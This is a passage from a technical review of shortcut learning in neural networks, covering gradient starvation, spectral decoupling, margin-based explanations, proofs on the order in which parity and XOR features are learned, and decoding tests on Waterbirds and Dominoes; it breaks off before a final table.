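These figures assume that the bias part of the network stays at its optimum, as Qiu and colleagues observed in their experiments. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that this part can be less stable. In a fully connected network trained on Coloured MNIST with a high learning rate, neurons that responded mainly to the bias early in training often stopped doing so, unlike those that responded mainly to the class. Large updates, presumably from misclassified conflicting samples, repeatedly reset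 a neuron's reliance on the bias. An average over all samples hides these jumps, so the calculation may overstate how long the bias slows learning of the target when updates are large.

For any *r* below 1, some training signal for the target remains, so this mechanism alone delays learning the target but doesn't prevent it. Qiu and colleagues trained networks on an unlimited supply of new samples, and the networks eventually learned the target perfectly even at *r* = 0.99.

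### Gradient starvation

The idea is older than this formula. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the term *gradient starvation* for when one feature loses training signal because another already classifies most samples correctly. They considered a class in which every sample contains feature 1 and only a share *q* also contains feature 2. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class.

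Every sample in the class strengthens the network's response to feature 1, but only a share *q* of them strengthens its response to feature 2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that feature 2 adds at most *q* times as much to the logit as feature 1 does. Suppose *q* = 0.1 and training stops once the network is 99.99% confident on every sample in the class, which takes a logit of 9.2 from feature 1. A sample with only feature 2 then gets a logit of at most 0.92, or a probability of 72%. Feature 1 would need a logit of 46 for the bound to allow 99%. Logits grow more slowly than the logarithm of training time, so in practice training never reaches 46.

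The proof assumes one hidden layer and starting weights for which the two classes activate separate neurons. It also assumes that the neglected feature is rarer, whereas every coloured digit has a shape. In an experiment closer to the coloured digits, from the same paper, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every picture of a dog and darkened every picture of a cat, so that *r* = 1. A network trained on these pictures got 100% of similarly altered test pictures right but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. Gradient starvation would explain this failure, but so would any other cause of a preference for simple features.

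Pezeshki and a partly different group developed a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*, which they published in 2021. They analyse a very wide two-class network, using the neural tangent kernel. In their theory, a "feature" is a pattern across the training samples, like the kernel's eigenvectors, and may not correspond to anything as recognisable as colour or shape. Feature *j* has a *strength* $s_j$, whose square is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, and a weight $u_{nj}$ in each sample *n*. The network's *response* to the feature is the weighted sum of the margins:

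$$z_j = \sum_n u_{nj}\, m_n$$

Feature *i* starves feature *j* if making *i* stronger lowers the fully trained network's response to *j*:

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The asterisk marks the value at the end of training. (The definition in the paper has $z_i$ where this one has $z_j$, but the paper's theorem uses the version given here.)

The analysis includes weight decay, a penalty with coefficient λ on the size of the weights. At the optimum, the weights are a sum over the training samples in which each sample counts in proportion to its prediction error. If a feature becomes stronger, the samples that contain it gain larger margins and their errors shrink. Those samples then contribute less to every other feature they contain.

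Pezeshki and colleagues proved that when two features overlap slightly in the samples, the stronger one reduces how much the network learns of the weaker one, an effect called gradient starvation. The theorem applies to very wide networks trained with weak weight decay on two classes and two features. Without overlap, each feature appears in its own sample and starvation does not occur.

The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size, which can be modest. One example in the paper has two samples and two features, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 for the first feature and −0.6 and 0.8 for the second. Solving the equations with λ = 1 and $s_2$ = 2 shows that raising $s_1$ from 2 to 6 increases the response to the first feature from 1.46 to 3.62 and reduces the response to the second from 0.21 to 0.16. This meets the definition of starvation, although the weaker feature keeps three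 quarters of its response.

The effect was stronger in a network with 500 hidden units that Pezeshki and colleagues trained on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through, the network separated the groups by the horizontal coordinate alone. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

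Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" mixes predictivity with availability. In the two-weight model with $b_c$ = 1 and $b_s$ = 2, the squared strengths, averaged over samples, are 4 and 1 at *r* = 0.5 but 4.84 and 0.16 at *r* = 0.95, even though the size of each attribute in the input is the same in both cases. The theorem therefore can't be used to tell whether a feature dominates because it is reliable or because it is easy to extract. The 4*r*(1 − *r*) calculation separates predictivity from availability, since *r* measures only predictivity, but it assumes that the network learns the bias first.

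### Penalising the logits

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy called *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logits. With two classes the squared logit equals the squared margin, so the new loss is

$$\sum_n \left[\log\left(1+e^{-m_n}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, m_n^2\right]$$

Each term depends on the margin of one sample. If the network is flexible enough to set every margin separately, the best margin *m* is the same for all samples and satisfies 1/(1 + $e^m$) = λ*m*. For λ = 0.01, it is about 3.4. Feature strengths do not appear in this equation, so a stronger feature no longer reduces the response to a weaker one.

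On biased data, a network that uses the bias gives aligned samples larger margins than conflicting ones. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps decreasing as any of these margins grows. The penalty lowers aligned margins that are too large, while the conflicting margins still need to rise. Learning the target is one way to do both. This argument fails at *r* = 1, where the bias alone can give every sample the same margin.

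Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on the two-class version of Coloured MNIST, with its noisy labels and reversed test colours.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation needs the two halves of the training data kept separate so that it can compare their colour correlations. Spectral decoupling used the pooled data and came slightly closer to the grey-image result.

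Pezeshki and colleagues tested what the networks had learned using grey digits, digits in reversed colours, blank grey images, and blank images with reversed colours. On the blank coloured images, ordinary training and spectral decoupling both gave 9.4% accuracy, about what a pure colour rule would get, so both networks had learned colour. Invariant risk minimisation gave 49.6%, which means the network ignored colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident in predictions based on colour alone, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. It reached 67.2% on digits in reversed colours, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training.

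The improvement is weak evidence that starvation caused the original failure, since colour predicts the training labels better than shape does in this dataset. Spectral decoupling lowered the network's training accuracy in a way that helped it on the reversed test. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the settings with access to the test condition, as is customary for this dataset, and describe the result only as a probe of how much control the method offers. The best setting switched the penalty on at step 450, about when ordinary overfitting began, so they suggest that one might be able to choose this setting without test data.

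On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. Sagawa and colleagues' method, which uses group labels during training, reached 87.78% in the worst group. For this experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues modified the spectral decoupling penalty to pull the logits towards a constant instead of zero, with a separate constant and penalty strength for each class. They chose these four numbers for the best worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing the groups.

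Separate settings for blond and non-blond people can also correct for the scarcity of blond people in the training images, so some of the gain may come from balancing the classes. Qiu and colleagues point out that class balancing repeatedly did about as well as more sophisticated debiasing methods in earlier studies of real datasets. A comparison with class balancing alone would show how much the logit penalty adds.

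### Large margins and memorised exceptions

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to the tendency of cross-entropy training to produce large margins. Their explanation concerns the classifier that training reaches, whereas the 4*r*(1 − *r*) factor describes how fast training reaches it.

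In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained on 1,000 samples with 300 inputs each. One input was the target, which equaled the label in every sample. Another was the bias, which was ten times as large and had *r* = 0.9. The other 298 were random noise. The classifier could have used the target alone, and it had fewer weights than there were samples. It reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data with *r* = 0.1. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, with a training loss of about 10⁻⁹, it did no better than chance.

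The classifier used the bias to fit the aligned samples and the noise to fit the conflicting ones. Noise distinguishes each sample from the others. Adding a small multiple of one sample's noise to the weights raises that sample's margin by about 298 times the multiplier, but typically changes any other sample's margin by only about 17 times the multiplier. A classifier can therefore fit a few exceptions individually with little effect on the rest. The memorized noise doesn't help on new samples, so the classifier got about 90% of aligned ones right but only about 30% of conflicting ones.

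Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier gives the bias more influence than the target if the bias conflicts with the target in fewer than a tenth of the samples, there are enough noise inputs for the number of conflicting samples, and the bias is large enough in the input. Since training converges to the max-margin classifier, more training cannot remove the reliance on the bias. In the two-weight model, which has no noise inputs, the max-margin classifier uses only the target.

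Memorisation could turn the delay described by 4*r*(1 − *r*) into a lasting failure to learn the target. The conflicting samples supply half of the remaining training signal for the target, and they also keep the bias logit from growing past log(*r*/(1 − *r*)). If the network memorises them individually, their errors disappear, along with their half of the signal. The bias logit can then keep growing, which shrinks the errors on the aligned samples and removes most of the other half. This would also explain why the networks that Qiu and colleagues trained on unlimited new samples did learn the target, since they had no fixed set of conflicting samples to memorise.

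As an alternative, Puli and colleagues propose training for equal margins. They prove that, in their linear task with fewer input dimensions than samples, any classifier that gives every training sample the same positive margin uses only the target. Their loss functions fall as a margin grows towards a threshold and rise beyond it. They report that, on several image and language tasks, these losses reduced reliance on the bias and did at least as well as two-stage methods that need more computation.

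The loss used in spectral decoupling has the same shape, so the success of either method is consistent with both explanations. Removing the dominant feature is a more direct test of competition. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment that does this by training a network in several rounds. After each round, the method identifies the strongest directions in the weights and blocks later updates along them. This was enough for the network to learn complex features that ordinary training had missed, without being told which features were spurious. The result supports the idea that the dominant features were suppressing the others, but it does not show whether they did so by shrinking the gradient or by making memorisation easy.

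*The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats competition between features and the fitting of noise as related but separate problems, since noise can interfere with learning even when the data contain no shortcut. An experiment that varied the two independently while keeping the bias and target the same could measure how much each hinders learning of the target.

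## What has been proved about the order of learning

The factor 4*r*(1 − *r*) applies to a network that has learned the bias but not the target. Since 2020, several groups have proved that training reaches this state in simplified settings. Almost all of their proofs concern networks with one hidden layer.

### The first gradient steps

Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that a network can come to rely on a linear feature within a few steps. In their simplified dataset, the first coordinate equals the label. The second is a three-slab feature, which is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other. The remaining *d* − 2 coordinates are random noise. The network has *k* ReLU units:

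$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij}x_i\Big)$$

They fix each output weight $v_j$ at $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ at random and train only the $w_{ij}$, using large batches. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *m*), which has no gradient once a sample's margin *m* exceeds 1. After a constant number of steps, with high probability,

$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| \le \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}$$

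The weight on the linear coordinate is therefore about √*d* times the weight on the slab coordinate, ignoring logarithms. With 10,000 coordinates, √*d* is 100.

The first gradient shows why. While the weights are small, the noise coordinates mostly determine which units are active, so each weight moves roughly in proportion to the average of the label times its coordinate. That average is 1 for the linear coordinate and 0 for the slab coordinate, where the values −1 and 1 cancel.

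At *r* = 1 there are no conflicting samples to correct this. About half the units respond to each class, so the linear coordinate alone gives a margin of about (*k*/2) × (1/√*k*) × (2/√*k*) = 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero. The theorem covers only this short run, which ends with the margins still just below 1, so it does not establish how longer training would affect the slab weight.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, allow conflicting samples. Each of their samples is the sum of a target vector $v_c$, a bias vector $v_s$ and random noise, and all the target and bias vectors are perpendicular to each other. They train a wide network with one hidden layer by gradient descent on the squared error. Early in training such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and the contributions of both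 attributes to the output grow in proportion to time. For two balanced classes, their formulas give the ratio

$$\frac{\text{contribution of the bias}}{\text{contribution of the target}} \approx \frac{\lVert v_s\rVert^2(2r-1)}{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}$$

The bias attribute contributes more when $\lVert v_s\rVert^2(2r-1) > \lVert v_c\rVert^2$, the same condition as in the two-weight model. The hidden layer therefore doesn't change which attribute contributes more at this stage.

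Both attributes are linear in that model. Qiu and colleagues compared nonlinear ones, using a parity of *s* bits as the bias and a longer parity of *c* bits as the target. A ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 is active when most of the *n* input bits are +1, so its activity is a majority vote. The gradient for the weight on bit $x_j$ depends on how closely this vote correlates with $yx_j$. This product is a parity of *c* − 1 bits if $x_j$ belongs to the target parity, because $x_j$ cancels out, and a parity of *c* + 1 bits if $x_j$ is irrelevant.

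Let $\xi_k$ be the correlation between the majority vote and a parity of *k* bits. The first gradient then distinguishes relevant bits from irrelevant ones by

$$\tfrac12\left|\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}\right| \ \text{(target bits)}, \qquad \left(r-\tfrac12\right)\left|\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}\right| \ \text{(bias bits)}$$

A majority vote gives very little information about a long parity. For a parity with a fixed, even number *k* of bits, the gap shrinks like $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ as the strings get longer, so it is much larger for the shorter parity. With a four-bit bias and a ten-bit target in strings of 21 bits, the exact coefficients show that the gap for bias bits is 20 × (2*r* − 1) times the gap for target bits. In strings of 201 bits, it is about 68,000 × (2*r* − 1) times as large.

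Qiu and colleagues use this gap to prove that a network can learn the bias parity, adapting an earlier proof for parities without a bias. Their proof is for an artificial training procedure that takes one large step on the hidden layer, deletes the weights with small gradients, and then trains only the output layer. The difficulty of long parities also depends on the input bits being uniformly random. Paren cites a proof by Daniely and Malach (2020) that gradient training can learn parities under some other input distributions.

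### Later classifiers

As the near-linear stage ends, noise becomes more important than size in the model that Yang and colleagues analysed. They define an attribute's noise-to-signal ratio as $R = \sigma/\lVert v\rVert$, where σ measures the noise in that attribute. On an aligned sample, the target's contribution to the output is then at most

$$|f(v_c)| \le \sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_s}{R_c} + \text{small terms}$$

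The labels are ±1, so with $R_s$ = 0.1 and $R_c$ = 1 the target contributes at most about 0.14. The theorem requires the number of conflicting samples to grow more slowly than the dataset, so *r* tends to 1.

Under that assumption, relying on the less noisy attribute is sensible. If two noisy measurements always indicate the same label, the least-squares combination uses them in proportion to 1/*R*², which gives the bias 99% of the influence in the example. The theorem therefore shows that the network finds a good linear predictor for aligned samples, but not that it prefers simple attributes to better ones. Yang and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on coloured digits and found that its output depended almost entirely on colour up to the second pass through the data.

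Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, studied the end point of training on data where only one coordinate is linearly separable. That coordinate is at least γ for one class and at most −γ for the other. Every other coordinate is 0 in one class and either −1 or 1 in the other, so no single threshold separates the classes. At least one of these still separates them perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. Within each class, the coordinates are independent.

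Their network is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and it trains on the cross-entropy loss in infinitesimally small steps. If γ is at least 1 and training converges, then under some technical conditions it converges to

$$f(x) = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(1+\gamma x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}$$

This function uses only the linear coordinate, no matter how many other coordinates could separate the classes. The result assumes that training converges, and it does not establish the order in which the network learns the coordinates. Morwani and colleagues leave deeper networks as an open problem.

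The theorem and the paper by Shah and colleagues seem to conflict because they define margin differently. Shah and colleagues expected a large-margin network to use the linear and slab coordinates equally. By margin they meant the distance from a sample to the decision boundary, which a network can increase by using both coordinates. The classifier in the theorem has the largest possible output margin for weights of a fixed total size, and weight on the linear coordinate increases that margin more than the same weight on the slab coordinate.

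Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks whose hidden weights barely change during training. The result requires the linear coordinate to be at least seven times as large as each of the others, so the bias is considerably more available as well as simpler.

They also looked for the effect in photographs, by training a network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 features computed by a pretrained ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell only from 91.9% to 91.5% when they kept an image's features along three directions in this feature space and replaced the rest with another image's. The network therefore relied almost entirely on those three directions, but the experiment doesn't show whether they described the bird or the background.

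### Parities and staircases in full training

No proof covers the parity networks' training from start to finish, so Qiu and colleagues studied it experimentally. Their standard network had 100 hidden units and received new random samples throughout. They counted the passes needed to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the target on balanced data (97.5% accuracy).

Simpler biases delayed the target more, and even a bias almost as complex as the target caused some delay. Stronger correlations also increased the delay, which was small up to about *r* = 0.8 and then rose sharply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this threshold arises because the first gradient favours the bias only when *r* is high enough, and because a strongly correlated bias is harder to unlearn.

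The first of these reasons does not fit their own formula. For a four-bit bias and a ten-bit target in strings of 21 bits, the gradient starts to favour the bias at about *r* = 0.52, far below 0.8. The factor 4*r*(1 − *r*) fits the threshold better.

The network eventually fit the target even at *r* = 0.99 when it had unlimited data. But when training used a fixed set of 20,000 samples, many parity runs ended with a low correlation with the target, and the outcome depended heavily on the random starting weights.

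Qiu and colleagues found a different order when they used a seven-bit staircase function as the bias and a 14-bit one as the target, with *r* = 0.9. The network learned both staircases at the same time, term by term, so there was no clear period in which it had learned the bias but none of the target. Debiasing methods that rely on finding conflicting samples early in training can fail in this case.

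### Separate neurons and a bias that persists

In the parity and staircase networks, the hidden units split into two groups. Some learned the bias early and kept most of their weight on the bias bits, while others learned the target later. Qiu and colleagues saw the same split in a four-layer network, where the target units of one layer took their input mainly from the target units of the layer below.

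A short argument explains why the early units do not switch to the target. Suppose a unit's weight on every bias bit is larger than all its weights on the target bits combined. Then the bias bits alone determine whether the unit is active. While it is active, its output is linear in the target bits, and no single bit of a parity carries any information about the label. Qiu and colleagues proved that the average gradient for such a unit's weights on the target bits is exactly zero. In a small network, this could leave too few units to learn the target.

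The evidence for separate groups in image networks is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer to predict either the target or the bias, then counted the units that received large weights:

| Dataset | Units used for the target | Units used for the bias | Units used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 135 | 72 | 6 |
| Dominoes | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| CelebA | 149 | 134 | 12 |

The overlaps of 6 and 5 units, which they take as a sign of separation, are no smaller than chance would produce. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, the network they describe for Waterbirds and Dominoes, has 2,048 units. Choosing 135 and 72 of them at random would give an average overlap of 4.7, and choosing 86 and 81 would give 3.4. The observed overlaps are therefore not evidence that training encodes the two attributes in separate units. The counts do show that a classifier can predict each attribute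 mostly from units that aren't needed to predict the other.

At high *r*, the bias also persisted after the parity networks had learned the target. A classifier could still recover it from the hidden layer after long training, and the weights of the bias units stayed large even with a penalty on large weights. At about *r* = 0.6, the bias faded as the network learned the target. This fits the calculation of the best bias margin, which stays positive at any *r* above 0.5 but is much smaller when the correlation is weak. However, that calculation assumes two separate groups of units, and nobody has proved that training keeps them separate.

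### A proof from start to finish

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves a result about ordinary training of both layers together, without the artificial stages of the parity proof. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe it as the first such analysis for a two-layer ReLU network trained with the logistic loss. Each input is a string of *d* bits. The target is the XOR of the first two, written as $y = -x_1x_2$, and the bias is the third bit, which equals *y* with probability *r*. The other bits are random. The network trains by stochastic gradient descent, using a new batch of samples at each step.

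Each hidden unit has an output weight *a*, a weight $w_s$ on the bias bit, and a component $w_c$ in the direction that helps compute XOR. These all start small, and training then goes through three phases.

1. *Sign alignment.* A unit with a positive output weight is useful for the bias if it responds to $x_3 = +1$, and a unit with a negative output weight if it responds to $x_3 = -1$. In some units $w_s$ starts with the wrong sign. The gradient pushes it towards the sign of *a*, and because $w_s$ is tiny at first, it soon crosses zero. This takes about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\eta$ steps, where η is the learning rate.

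2. *Exponential growth.* Once the signs agree, a larger *a* makes $w_s$ grow faster and a larger $w_s$ makes *a* grow faster, so the bias grows exponentially. The XOR component can also grow exponentially, but the initial push it receives is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. After roughly log log *d* / η steps, the network's prediction on a typical sample is simply the value of the bias bit. Aligned samples have a positive margin and conflicting samples a negative one of about the same size.

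3. *Slow growth and suppression.* Most of the training time falls in this phase. If $\bar\gamma$ is the average size of the margin, the updates are approximately

$$\Delta w_s \approx \eta\, w_s\left(r - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right), \qquad \Delta \lVert w_c\rVert \lesssim \eta\, e^{-\bar\gamma}\, w_s^2\, \lVert w_c\rVert$$

The fraction in the first formula is the network's confidence in the label that the bias indicates. The bias keeps growing, but more and more slowly, until this confidence reaches *r*. The second formula is an upper bound that leaves out a small additive term. Its factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ is roughly the prediction error on aligned samples, so the target's growth slows as the network becomes more confident on those samples.

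The theorem describes the network after *T* steps, where *T* is log *d* / (η log log *d*) or log *d* / η, up to a constant, depending on the size of the starting weights. With high probability,

$$\text{accuracy on aligned samples} \ge 1 - d^{-C}, \qquad \text{accuracy on conflicting samples} \le d^{-C}$$

for some constant *C* > 0. As the strings get longer, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0.

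The result assumes that the conflicting share, 1 − *r*, shrinks faster than 1/log *d*. The proof needs the bias to keep growing until the average margin is about log log *d*, where $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ is about 1/log *d*. If the conflicting share were larger than 1/log *d*, the bias would stop growing too soon. The results for the earlier phases do not need this assumption, so they also hold for a fixed *r*.

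The condition describes a limit and gives no threshold for any particular *d*, so it does not establish whether a conflicting share of 0.01 is small enough at *d* = 3,000, where 1/log *d* is about 0.12. The suppression is also modest at this size, since $e^{-\bar\gamma}$ falls only to about 0.12 by the end.

LaBonte and Muthukumar compare their result with an earlier proof by Glasgow that a similar network learns XOR in about log *d* / η steps when the data has no bias attribute. The comparison is slightly inexact. In the version of their theorem with ordinary batch sizes, training stops sooner by a factor of log log *d*. The other version allows the full time but uses much smaller starting weights, which LaBonte and Muthukumar think slow the learning of XOR further. Some of the failure to learn XOR may therefore come from the shorter training or the smaller starting weights.

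### When the conflicting share is fixed

In most datasets *r* is a fixed number, such as 0.99. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence for this case, but it suggests a different outcome, in which the bias weights overshoot the level where the network's confidence equals *r* and then shrink. This weakens the suppression and may let the target grow.

In simulations with 100 bits and ten hidden units, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps when a large enough share of the samples was conflicting. The network eventually classified both aligned and conflicting samples correctly. As in the parity experiments, different units represented the target and the bias, and the bias did not disappear.

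They also solved a simplified model with a single unit, in which the target grows exponentially at the rate

$$2r(1-r)\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

The first part, 2*r*(1 − *r*), is the average pull on the target once a network has learned only the bias. The logarithm appears because the unit's output weight has grown along with the bias, and a larger output weight speeds up further learning. The rate is 0.40 at *r* = 0.9 and 0.09 at *r* = 0.99, so the target takes more than four times as long to catch up at *r* = 0.99.

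This model is weaker evidence than the simulations because it assumes that the target grows at the rate given by its upper bound, and that it grows inside the unit that already carries the bias. A unit dominated by the bias bit cannot compute XOR, for the same reason that Qiu and colleagues found no gradient on the target bits of such units. In the simulations, the units that learned XOR were the ones with small bias weights.

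### Common ground, and the distance from image networks

Experiments on more realistic data suggest a similar order of learning. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying training dynamics, summarises evidence that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then differences in how pairs of input features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Refinetti and colleagues established this order in 2023, and Belrose and colleagues extended the result to real data in 2024.

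Several of the theorems fit this pattern. A linear bias changes the class averages, a three-slab feature changes only the variance of a coordinate, and XOR changes only how two bits vary together. A four-bit parity doesn't show up in any statistic of fewer than four bits, nor a ten-bit parity in any of fewer than ten. But *Position* also raises another possibility, that networks favour whatever patterns are unusually frequent in the training data, and simple patterns happen to be common in natural data.

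The order also depends on the training rule, so the theorem that strong features are learned first holds for gradient descent but not for every training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) draws on theorems by Vasudeva and colleagues to compare ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across directions. The comparison uses deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity. Gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, and a component of strength *s* takes time proportional to 1/*s*, so it learns the strongest first. The idealised Muon learns all the components together and completes each in time proportional to √*s*, so it finishes the weakest first.

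All the proofs for networks with a nonlinear hidden layer use data in which the attributes are easier to separate than they are in pictures. They put the target and the bias in different coordinates or perpendicular directions, whereas the colour and shape of a digit occupy the same pixels. The networks in these proofs also lack convolutional layers, which change what is simple for an image network to learn.

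The assumptions about *r* matter just as much. Shah and colleagues and Morwani and colleagues assume *r* = 1, while the strongest conclusions of Yang and colleagues and of LaBonte and Muthukumar require *r* to approach 1. Qiu and colleagues allow a fixed *r* but analyse separate stages of training, and Fazla and Hashemi also allow a fixed *r* but cover only the early stage. None of these papers proves that a nonlinear network trained on a fixed dataset at *r* = 0.99 will neglect the target permanently. Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues prove lasting reliance on the bias attribute at a fixed *r*, but for linear classifiers, and both proofs depend on the classifier being able to fit a small number of conflicting samples easily. The XOR proof does not cover that mechanism, because its network receives new samples at every step.

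## Whether the target attribute is missing or outweighed

None of these proofs establishes which attributes a network trained at *r* = 0.99 represents once training ends. If it gets most conflicting samples wrong, its hidden layers may not represent the target, or they may represent it while the last layer gives the bias more weight. People describe both cases as the bias "crowding out" the target, but the network needs new features only if the target is missing. If the target is outweighed, changing the last layer's weights is enough.

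A target is easily outweighed. Suppose the target part of a two-class network adds a margin *c* to every sample, while the bias part adds *s* on aligned samples and subtracts *s* on conflicting ones. At *r* = 0.99 and *c* = 2, the value of *s* with the lowest loss is about 2.9. Every conflicting sample then has a margin of −0.9 and the network gets all of them wrong, although the target part alone would classify every sample correctly. If *s* stays at its best value, the target wins only when

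$$c > \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{3r-1}{1-r}$$

which is 1.81 at *r* = 0.95 and 2.64 at *r* = 0.99. A network can therefore score 0% on the conflicting samples and still represent the target perfectly.

### What a decoder can establish

A decoding test measures whether the target can be decoded from the trained network, as Hermann and Lampinen did for attributes in untrained networks. The bias must not predict the target in the images used to fit the decoder, or the decoder could score well by using the bias. Low accuracy suggests that the target is missing from the network, while high accuracy suggests that it is present but outweighed by the bias.

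High decoding accuracy is only limited evidence that a network learned an attribute, because the decoder is itself trained on labels and can exploit information that the network carries but never uses. A decoder can identify some attributes even from a network with random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with the Dominoes images by training a network only on the upper half, a zero or a one, and then fitting a decoder for the lower half. The decoder reached 92.5% accuracy at telling sevens from nines and 92.1% at telling coats from dresses, though the network's training required neither distinction, so accuracy that high on these pairs is no evidence that a network learned them. For cars and trucks, the decoder reached only 61.4%.

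A linear decoder can also miss information that is encoded nonlinearly, so a low score is stronger evidence that the target attribute is missing if nonlinear decoders fail too.

Another test keeps the network's own last layer and removes the bias from the image. If the network then classifies the image correctly, its existing weights already use the target. But the blank area this leaves may not be neutral. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a black upper half in a Dominoes image resembles a one more than a zero, because ones have fewer white pixels.

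### Evidence that training suppresses the target

Hermann and Lampinen found the clearest case of suppression in images. They trained AlexNet on 4,900 images of objects that vary in shape, texture and colour, with colour and shape both matching the label perfectly. After training, colour was almost perfectly decodable, but shape was less decodable in two of the upper layers than before training. When shape and texture both matched the label instead, texture was less decodable in the last convolutional stage than before training.

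Attributes unrelated to the label also became less decodable during training. So even though shape perfectly predicted the label, its decodability fell much like that of an irrelevant attribute, as expected from gradient starvation.

However, shape was only partly suppressed, and the drop could have happened without any pressure to remove it. As training amplifies colour, shape accounts for a smaller part of the variation in the activations, which may make it harder for a decoder to pick out.

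Their binary strings are a stronger example of a missing target. The hard feature, an exclusive-or, matched the label 90% of the time. A decoder could recover it reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did little better. Yet decoders could read single input bits with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the string that didn't predict the label. The network had kept some information about the input bits that make up the exclusive-or without computing it. This happened even though the easy feature didn't match the label perfectly, so an imperfect easy feature does not guarantee that a network represents the target. With only 256 training strings, though, the network had few examples in which the easy feature was wrong.

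### Birds without their backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks, starting from ImageNet weights, on versions of Waterbirds with several different shares of bias-aligned images. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on images of birds against plain grey, which removed the bias. They then reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the bias. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

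| Target | Training images | Both attributes present | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird | *r* = 0.5 | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| bird | *r* = 0.95 | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| bird | *r* = 1 | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| bird | birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |
| background | *r* = 0.5 | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| background | *r* = 0.95 | 77.4% | 93.1% |
| background | *r* = 1 | 36.1% | 92.7% |
| background | backgrounds alone | 91.8% | 92.4% |

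When the background was removed from the images, even the network trained without any conflicting samples classified birds almost as well as one trained on birds alone. The bird features were present, and the last layer could use them when no background conflicted with them.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a full image was close to the sum of the logits for its bird and its background shown separately. So the network processed the two almost independently and added the results, as the calculation with *c* and *s* assumes.

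The drop from 93.7% to 73.8% does not isolate the effect of learned bias, because unfamiliar scenery evidently lowers a bird classifier's accuracy by itself. A network trained on grey backgrounds, which could not have learned the correlation, reached only 75.2% on the full images. The network trained at *r* = 0.5 is the better comparison. It reached 91.9%, so the correlation lowered accuracy by 18 points.

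The reversed task fits poorly with the idea that one attribute must be the easy one. The bird and the background harmed recognition of each other about equally. Both biases are malignant in Nam and colleagues' terms, a combination that did not occur in their own swap experiments. With ImageNet weights, both attributes are probably easy from the start, and the network relies on whatever mixture of them fits the training data.

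### Dominoes and coloured digits

Pretraining cannot explain the results on Dominoes, where Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, from random weights. At *r* = 1, the network scored 0% in the worst group on all three versions, which is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding of total reliance on the digit. At *r* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.99, a decoder could classify the lower half almost as accurately as a network trained on that half alone, even when the lower half showed a car or a truck.

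At *r* = 1, the outcome depended on which images were in the lower half. Decoding accuracy for sevens and nines was 99%, well above the 92% from the network trained only on zeros and ones, so the network had learned something specific about them. Accuracy for coats and dresses was high but no better than from that baseline network, so they may have been decodable only because features for recognising digits also work for other simple shapes. Accuracy for cars and trucks was also near its baseline, which was low, so the target was mostly missing in that version.

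Kirichenko and colleagues obtained a finer scale with coloured digits, using five colours and five classes of two digits each. They trained a small convolutional network, then refitted its last layer on images with random colours. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

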